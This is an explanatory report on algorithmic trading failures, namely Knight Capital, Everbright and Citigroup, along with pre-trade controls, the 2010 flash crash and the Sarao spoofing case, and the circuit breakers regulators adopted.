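The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares of 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

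### The safeguards that Knight had

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC order does not give the number of other automatic messages these employees received, so it is hard to judge how much the 97 should have stood out.

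Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached the router, so those checks could not catch errors introduced in the router itself. The 212 customer orders were valid, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also required each order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this limit did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

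The unwanted shares collected in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At the day's average pace, the router exceeded the limit in less than a second. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

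Senior employees at Knight saw the positions growing on a risk screen when the market opened. The screen sent no alerts, so someone had to be watching it to notice a problem. It also did not display the limits, which viewers had to know already. In heavy trading, it ran late and gave inaccurate figures.

Knight's technicians saw the problem, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and the router went on trading while they searched for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Restoring the previous version is normally a sensible response to a bad update, but this one contained Power Peg. Flagged orders were still arriving, so the fault spread to those seven servers.

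One of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that stopped automatically when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control but had not built one for the router.

Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using made-up data after a weekend test. The desk sent out quotes based on that data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to the test's checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

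### What a working limit would have saved

Knight's long and short positions together came to $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily for 45 minutes, they grew by about $148 million a minute. A firm-wide limit that allowed L million dollars of positions on top of Knight's normal ones would have stopped the router after

L / 148 minutes

Knight lost about 6.9 cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. Applying that rate to smaller totals gives these estimates:

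| Automatic limit | Time until trading stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The position probably did not grow steadily, since the failed repair must have added to the flow of orders. That would change the times in the table but not the cap on the position. The estimated losses may be too high, because a firm can close a small position without moving prices as much. But the limit would have to count orders that had not yet traded as well as completed trades, and Knight's existing position limits did not.

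The limit would also have to apply to the combined size of long and short positions, because Knight's differed by only $350 million. Again assuming steady growth, a $100 million limit on that difference would have stopped the router only after about 13 minutes, when the positions would have totaled $1.9 billion.

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have worked better than any dollar limit. Such a check would have blocked further child orders once a customer's order was filled, stopping the fault at the first surplus order.

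### A re-order function in Shanghai

On August 16, 2013, a program at Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, mistakenly placed orders for 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of shares. Everbright was trading an exchange-traded fund, whose units trade like shares and represent a basket of 180 stocks. When the units cost more than the basket, a trader can buy the stocks, exchange them for units and sell the units at a profit. At Everbright, a trader decided when to trade and the program placed the orders.

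Northwest Normal University's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case on the incident, reproduces the company's report. The trader had a limit of 80 million yuan for the day and sent three sets of orders that morning, none for more than 2 million yuan. Three minutes after the third set, the program generated 26,082 more orders in two seconds, with a total value of more than 290 times the trader's daily limit.

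Ouyang Liangyi, a finance professor at Peking University, describes the cause in *光大乌龙指:人错还是程序错?*. The trader wanted to resend some orders and asked a programmer how the re-order function worked. The programmer pressed the button to show him. The program should have bought the 24 missing shares, but it called the wrong function and ordered 24 complete baskets, each worth about 1 billion yuan. A check on the available money should have blocked the orders, but a separate fault made it fail for orders of this type. Everbright had never tested the re-order function.

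*Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that the company had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days and had never included the department in its internal risk controls. China's securities regulator at first found no evidence of human error, according to Shanghai Daily's *Stock surge blamed on flaws in the system*, while Ouyang calls the incident mainly a human error. The regulator was referring to the employees at the keyboard, who pressed a button that should have been harmless, whereas Ouyang blames the executives who let the department operate outside the risk controls.

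Every order was within the exchange's rules on price and size, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, so those limits did not stop the buying. The largest order was for 996,900 shares. A limit on each order does little against a program that sends thousands of them, and the exchange could not tell from the outside whether Everbright wanted the shares. Its monitoring system raised dozens of alerts, and its staff traced the buying to Everbright at 11:06 and telephoned the firm at 11:07.

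Everbright's trader noticed the abnormal trades at about the same time and canceled the remaining orders. By then Everbright had bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, the Shanghai index had risen by almost 6%, and 71 stocks had reached the maximum daily rise of 10%. The cancellation may have been less orderly than the company's report suggests, judging by the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

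Unlike Knight, Everbright had a written rule, in its handbook, that traders should hedge after a system fault. Hedging means taking an opposite position so that a fall in prices does less damage. Traders began selling stock index futures before lunch. In the afternoon, on senior managers' orders, they sold thousands more contracts, as well as units of the funds. The public still did not know why the market had jumped, and the company secretary had denied the rumor of a mistaken order. Everbright did not announce the error until 14:19.

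China's regulator treated the afternoon sales as insider trading because Everbright had information that its buyers lacked. The sales had made 87.2 million yuan, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The regulator confiscated this and fined the company five times as much, for a total of 523 million yuan. It also banned four executives from the industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The penalty was far larger than the company's trading loss that day, which Shanghai Daily put at 194 million yuan. Everbright's emergency rule addressed the firm's own losses but did not require anyone to inform the market.

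The exchange let all the trades stand. Canceling them would have helped investors who had bought at the highest prices but hurt those who had sold to them, and Chinese law did not allow the exchange to change trades made under its rules.

### A number in the wrong field

A person made the original mistake at Citigroup in London on May 2, 2022. Two British regulators described it in detail when they fined the bank, in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). (The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.)

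A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader checked the total, but the figure they looked at depended on a price from an outside data feed that was unavailable. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value. A blank field would have been a safer default, because nobody could have mistaken it for confirmation.

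Citigroup's software had hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss. The order set off 711 of them in a single pop-up window, which displayed 18 lines at a time. At the bottom of the list was a soft block for baskets over $100 million, but the missing market data that had weakened the trader's own check also kept this warning from showing the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to scroll through them. A second window then showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

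| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After two hard blocks in the order form | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | $189 billion |
| After the trading system suspended 242 orders | About $26 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader canceled | $1.4 billion |

The blocks removed most of the error, but the rest was still hundreds of times too large. Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket at this desk, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. Citigroup did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock in a basket, which it cut to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended an order when the stock's price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

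Monitoring by other staff also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave, and the colleague covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The same desk noticed that European prices were falling and checked the newswires for the reason. A separate monitoring team received only 8 of 234 suspension alerts because its software had filtered out the rest. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trading had stopped.

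The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m., eleven minutes after sending the order, when he or she noticed that the desk's positions were hundreds of millions of dollars in the wrong direction. Canceling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader had chosen an execution program that spread the sale over the rest of the day to get a good price, which gave the trader time to catch the error. The loss could have been much larger if the program had sent the whole order at once.

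Citigroup's British supervisors had repeatedly criticized its trading controls since 2018, and so had its own auditors. In May 2018 the bank lost $2.7 million when it sent an exchange the buying half of a paired trade without the selling half. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed a limit on the size of their own trades 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required.

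The two fines came to £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling early.

### Limits that did not block anything

| | Knight | Everbright | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted position | $6.65 billion | About $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Time until someone stopped it | 45 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Loss | $460 million | About $32 million | $48 million |
| Loss as a share of the position | 6.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
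| Lowest limit that the firm had set | $2 million | 80 million yuan (about $13 million) | $100 million |

Each firm had set a limit low enough to prevent nearly all of its loss. Knight had not connected its limit to the router, Everbright's failed because of a bug, and Citigroup's trader could dismiss the warning. Software that compares an order with a limit is simple, but its effectiveness depends on whether it runs at the last point before the market, whether it counts everything the firm has sent, and whether anybody at the trading desk can switch it off.

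A few mistakes can be caught without a limit chosen in advance. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. According to Ouyang, only 14,500 J-Com shares were available for trading, and Mizuho lost 40 billion yen. Checking whether the shares existed would have caught the error.

### What the rules require

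The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure when Knight's router malfunctioned. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the accident. It requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. These must stop orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

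Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error nobody noticed, confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the accident had cost it, so the fine probably gave Knight little extra reason to avoid another accident.

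This case alone does not show that the rule is useless. Orders that pre-trade controls block do not normally make the news, and nobody publishes a count of the accidents that these controls prevent.

European rules are more detailed. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018 and treats trading as algorithmic if a program decides any aspect of an order, such as its timing or size, with little or no human involvement. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading does not count as algorithmic if the program only chooses which exchange to send the order to. Citigroup's sale fell under the British version of these rules because a program divided it up and timed the pieces, even though a person had started it.

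A set of technical standards called RTS 6 requires firms to test each program away from the live market and start using it under preset limits. Firms must block orders with an extreme price or size, and shut down a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must reach the people monitoring trading within five seconds. Britain kept these standards when it left the EU, and both of its regulators also have their own rules requiring firms to prevent mistaken orders.

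The shutdown after repeated trades addresses Knight's fault almost exactly. The testing requirement might have caught the fault in Everbright's re-order function, if someone had thought to test that button. The standards were already in force when Citigroup's error occurred. The bank tested its systems one at a time, so it missed what happened when a mistaken order passed from one to the next. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

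RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, a function that immediately cancels all of a firm's open orders. The American rule does not mention one by name, although the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a system. A kill switch would have been very useful to Knight in the first minute, but it cannot reverse completed trades, so it becomes less useful with every minute people spend deciding whether to use it.

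Staff have decent reasons to hesitate before pressing the switch. A broker that disconnects stops serving its customers, and a market maker can no longer trade to reduce the risk of the shares it already holds. If the alarm is false, whoever pressed the switch has to explain the cost. Firms can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance when to use the switch, or by setting a limit that triggers it automatically. An automatic trigger will sometimes stop a program that is working properly on an unusual day, but that seems acceptable for a firm that can build up $148 million of unwanted positions a minute.

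### How well firms comply

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covers ten firms that trade with their own money. Compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly among them, and some had out-of-date policies, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that many firms had improved their governance since a 2018 review, but the regulator still found material weaknesses in testing, oversight by compliance staff and surveillance for market abuse.

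The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that two of the ten firms had to give the regulator formal assurances that they would make progress. Ten firms are too few to support a percentage for the whole industry. But it is a little worrying that firms whose whole business depends on such programs still had weaknesses in testing three years after Citigroup's accident.

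In 2024, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed pre-trade controls with national authorities. *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (Mondo Visione, 2025) reports that most investment firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management. But firms with pre-trade controls can still be poorly protected. Citigroup had such controls, but some were missing, some were too loose and others were easy to override.

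ESMA followed up in February 2026 with guidance for national supervisors. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* links it to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, on the morning of Citigroup's error. The guidance covers hard and soft blocks and firms that buy their trading systems from outside suppliers. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. It chose these topics partly because national supervisors had been handling them in different ways. The guidance is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to read it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

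### A newer failure, at an exchange

Exchanges run software too, and a fault in it can affect every firm at once. One morning in January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions, which set each day's first prices, for more than 2,800 securities, according to NYU Law's *New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026). Prices swung wildly, automatic rules paused trading in 84 of the securities, and thousands of trades had to be canceled. By comparison, Knight's fault had reached 154 stocks. The exchange agreed in March 2026 to pay $9 million without admitting or denying the SEC's claims, as Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026) reported. A broker's own pre-trade controls give little protection against an exchange's fault, because the broker's orders may be correct when they arrive.

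The SEC took more than three years to settle that case, and the British regulators took two years to publish their findings on Citigroup. So a serious malfunction in 2025 or 2026 may not have a detailed public account yet, and smaller malfunctions may never have one. Regulators disclosed Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 and Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 in documents they published because of a later, much larger accident at each firm.

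## When many trading programs react to one another

Markets have also crashed without anyone finding a malfunction like Knight's or Everbright's. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5–6% in less than five minutes, then recovered most of that drop within about a quarter of an hour. The crash temporarily erased about $1 trillion of market value. No news explained the crash, and the programs involved mostly did what their owners had designed them to do.

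### The flash crash, minute by minute

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings and adds its own analysis.

The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts traded electronically in Chicago. Each was worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can sell these futures to hedge against a fall in share prices.

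| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:42 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy have dwindled to fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
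| About 2:52 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:08 | Futures are nearly back to their earlier price, and most shares trade normally |

Before the program started, bad news from Europe had made prices volatile, and there were fewer waiting orders than usual. The seller, later identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, used the fixed-share rule described earlier. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

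At first, high-frequency traders, slower market makers and investors who thought the price was attractive bought the contracts. Arbitrage programs also bought futures and simultaneously sold the shares in the index, or units of SPY, a fund that holds them. These sales protected the arbitrageurs from a further fall, but also spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market in New York.

The fast traders did not want to hold many contracts, so they soon began to sell as well, often to one another. The joint report calls this "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

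The exchange's Stop Logic software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger another. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price.

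Some individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the futures had started to recover. Many firms' programs had stopped quoting because prices had moved so far that the data might have been wrong. Small investors' orders to sell at any price therefore reached stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Market makers did not mean to trade at these prices and posted them to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) mentions that Apple shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 each.

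Exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They canceled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half that price could not undo the sale.

### How rising volume speeds up selling

A fixed-share program sells more when trading volume is high, because high volume usually means there are more buyers and larger sales won't move the price. But when fast traders resell the same contract to one another, each sale adds to the volume even though no more investors want to own the contract.

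Suppose everyone else trades B contracts a minute and the program sells a fraction p of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands m times during that minute, counting the program's own sale. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − p × m)

provided that p × m is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute. At a fraction of 9%, this happens once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times.

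The next table uses an invented market with 20,000 other trades a minute and a program that sells 9% of recent volume.

| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands once | Six times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 10,560 |
| Time to sell 75,000 | 38 minutes | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |

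Investors' demand is the same in all three columns. In the last column, the program is selling more than five times as fast by the fifth minute because it is responding to trades that its own sales set off.

The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes, or 5,700 a minute, while the price was rising. So fast selling did not drive the price down by itself. There were enough buyers for twice as many contracts a minute after the pause, but not before it.

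A rule that took price and time into account would have slowed the selling when buyers were scarce. The joint report notes that the same company had sold a similar amount within the previous year, using people as well as programs that factored in price and time. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

### Why no program had to malfunction

Each program's behavior was reasonable for its owner. Keeping a fund's sales to 9% of trading volume sounds cautious. A market maker that keeps its inventory small protects itself from this kind of fall. An arbitrage program that buys cheap futures and sells expensive shares normally helps keep the two prices in line.

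The controls that would have saved Knight would not have helped much here. A pre-trade limit blocks orders that a firm sends by mistake, but the fund company intended to sell all 75,000 contracts. Its orders were also small, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says other traders did not know their total size.

Some safety measures made the crash worse. A firm is safer if its program stops trading when prices move too far than if it keeps buying. But the same fall in price can stop the programs at many firms, so that many buyers leave the market at once. For the market as a whole, this resembles a common-cause failure. No single firm could have prevented it by testing its own program more thoroughly.

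Trading between programs has become more common since then. A CFTC study (2019) found that the share of futures volume with automated systems on both sides grew over six years. But high volume is not dangerous in itself. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the crash with August 9, 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of electronic messages. That day the market was under similar stress and its price followed a similar path over the same hour, but the price did not suddenly collapse.

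### The exchange's defense of the seller

CME Group disputed the seller's share of the blame the day after the official report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and that the program made more than half its sales while the market was rising. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

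That last figure differs from the program's 9% setting because the rule used the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new.

The percentages are a weak defense because they compare the program's sales with a total that includes resales. If fast traders pass a contract among themselves ten times, volume rises by ten, but somebody still has to hold it afterward. The fund company's sales caused the largest one-day change in any trader's position that year. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The program sold about that many before the pause.

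CME Group is right that the sales alone do not explain the crash, since the program's larger and faster sales after the pause did no such damage. But CME had some reason to defend both its customer and its market. Aldrich's team, using data it bought from the exchange, sided with the official account and concluded that nervous market conditions, combined with the size and method of the sale, were enough to explain the crash.

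Nanex, a market data company, claimed that the program handling the sale never sent orders that could trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund company's records, found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. An account qualified if its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume and its holdings stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They grouped the accounts using trades from the three days before the crash, so an account's behavior during the crash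 could not affect its group.

The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so the two groups could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The researchers found that arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of the rest. Many of them could hold more contracts because they were selling shares at the same time.

For each second, the researchers then compared the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Market makers did the opposite, as traditional dealers would. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not.

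The fast traders did not panic or suddenly switch to a more aggressive strategy, but their normal strategy was to sell as prices fell. On a quiet day this does little damage because others soon buy. On May 6 few buyers were left, and shortly before the pause the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, just as the price fell much further. Until after the pause, market makers kept the contracts they had accumulated.

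The 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, said more bluntly that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. This is still a fair reading of the evidence, because a fall can accelerate without any change in traders' behavior if their usual trading already pushes prices in the direction they are moving.

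High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% on the previous days to 29% on May 6. But total volume more than doubled, so they must have traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

The study's records contained only completed trades, so the researchers could not see traders canceling their quotes, which is the usual way to withdraw from a market. The study adds detail to the joint report but is not an independent check on it, because the report relied partly on a preliminary version of this research and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

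### Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, the American authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts on a large scale from his parents' house near London. He also used spoofing, the offense of placing orders with the intention of canceling them. The civil complaint, CFTC (2015), describes a program that usually kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the visible order book, each one price step from the next. When it announced the case, the CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

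The theory is plausible because anyone can see the E-mini's waiting orders at ten price levels above and below the last trade. If programs or people take large sell orders there as a sign that the price will fall, they may lower their bids or stop buying.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full record of orders, timed to a thousandth of a second. Sell orders far from the current price built up substantially in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with Sarao's method. But when the researchers examined a variety of days, they found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices, and any effect was tiny. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it in any case.

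They could not rule it out. Nobody outside the firms knows what rules their programs followed that day, and some may have been searching for these distant orders. The study was also a draft by three academics, one of whom was a former SEC commissioner, according to Fortune (2016). The CFTC's complaint, however, came with a statement from Terry Hendershott, whose research on automatic quotes appeared earlier. He suggested that the imbalance from Sarao's orders may have been partly responsible for the crash.

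In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010, and agreed to more than $38 million in penalties. A court then permanently banned him from trading, according to a second CFTC release (2016).

His admissions establish that he manipulated the market, but they are little evidence of what caused the crash. He had faced 22 charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years, which gave him a strong reason to accept the government's version of events, and because he pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to prove their theory at trial. He also admitted trying to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times over five years, but the market collapsed in this way only once, so at most his orders made a fragile market slightly worse.

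At his sentencing in January 2020, prosecutors asked the judge to spare him prison because he had helped them with other cases. She ordered a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had spent in a London jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His contribution to the crash was still "a subject of considerable debate", according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

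### Other fast crashes

Sudden moves have since hit several other markets, with different triggers.

| Date | Market | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2014 | U.S. government bonds | The ten-year yield fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, all within 12 minutes |
| August 24, 2015 | U.S. shares and funds | Prices plunged at the opening, and exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times |
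| October 7, 2016 | The British pound | It fell by about 9% against the dollar soon after midnight in London, then quickly recovered much of the loss |
| October 10–11, 2025 | Cryptocurrencies | Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within a day |

A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the 2014 episode was a sudden rise in prices, with too few sellers rather than too few buyers. The U.S. Treasury and four other U.S. agencies investigated it and found no single cause. As in 2010, volume was very high but few orders were waiting, so a program that used volume to judge how easy it was to trade would again have been wrong.

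The pound fell at an hour when few dealers were working, so the market had little capacity to absorb even a moderately large sale. Central bankers who studied the episode likewise found several causes.

An American threat of new tariffs on China started the cryptocurrency crash, but a simpler feedback made it worse. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000, borrows $90,000 and buys $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin a little before that point to protect the loan. The sale pushes the price down, which brings the next borrower to the same point. A smaller fall can start this process if traders have borrowed more relative to their own money. These programs respond to the falling price itself, whereas a fixed-share seller speeds up only if volume rises.

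Bitcoin regained only part of its loss over the next few days. A price can recover fully if it fell only because buyers were briefly absent, but the tariff threat gave investors a reason to value bitcoin less.

### Pauses and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading on an exchange after a large or fast price move. In 2010 the United States already had one for the whole stock market, but it required a 10% fall and did not take effect on May 6. Individual shares had no comparable rule. In its statement on the official report, CME Group urged stock exchanges to adopt brief automatic pauses like its own and to abolish stub quotes. It had already asked for the same circuit breakers on every stock exchange and trading venue. If only one exchange pauses, orders can go to another where the price is still falling.

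The SEC and the exchanges quickly began a trial that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. An obvious weakness was that the pause could start only after a trade had taken place at a bad price.

Price bands, which replaced the trial rule from 2013, block a bad trade before it happens. An exchange calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and refuses any trade more than a set percentage above or below it, normally 5% for a large company. If the average is $40, the share can trade only between $38 and $42, so an order to sell at any price can't be filled at a stub quote of one cent. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

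Under the market-wide rule, trading now pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% and again when it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day.

### When a pause brings buyers back

The best-known success is the five-second pause in E-mini trading in May 2010. Prices had been falling for several minutes and started to rise almost as soon as trading resumed. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter and change their orders, and the official account also links it to the recovery. A pause helps in a fall like this because programs and people who want to buy cannot tell how much more selling is coming while the price is still dropping. The auction afterward gathers the orders and finds a price at which buyers and sellers match.

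The timing is good evidence but not proof. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY arrived later and later during the crash. Shortly after the futures pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late. Traders who had withdrawn because the data made no sense may have returned once they could tell which prices were old. The pause may have been necessary for their return, or it may have had little to do with it. The researchers called their finding preliminary.

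In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule paused the American stock market on four days. The S&P 500 ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so on three of them it closed below the level that had triggered the pause. A pause gives people time to find buyers who have not yet reacted, but it can't make shares worth more. Investors had new and alarming information, so the lower closes were not a failure of the rule.

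### When a pause makes things worse

Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it, because they might then be unable to sell for some time. Economists call this the magnet effect. The clearest example comes from China, which introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits that day and again on January 7, when it fell to the 7% limit about a minute after trading resumed from the 5% pause. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

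Bad economic news was already pushing Chinese shares down, so some of the selling would have happened without the limits. But the two limits were badly chosen. After the first pause, which gave sellers 15 minutes to think, they knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The first two American limits are 6 percentage points apart, and the second only pauses trading again, so sellers have much less reason to rush.

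A pause can also damage markets that depend on the paused one. When the pound fell in 2016, CME automatically paused trading in its currency futures, but banks and dealers could still trade pounds elsewhere. Many of their programs used the futures price as a guide. Without it, some stopped quoting, which left fewer buyers in the markets that were still open.

August 24, 2015, was worse because trading in so many securities paused at once. Arbitrageurs normally keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but to do so they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, trading in many of the shares had not started or had already paused.

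Suppose a fund invests equally in the shares of 100 companies, and 30 of those shares aren't trading. If those 30 might reopen anywhere from their last price to 20% below it, the fund's value could be anywhere within a 6% range. An arbitrageur who buys the fund also can't sell those 30 shares to cover the risk, so a careful arbitrageur will bid at least 6% below the fund's normal value or won't bid at all. One fund that held the S&P 500's shares in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40%, far more than the shares themselves.

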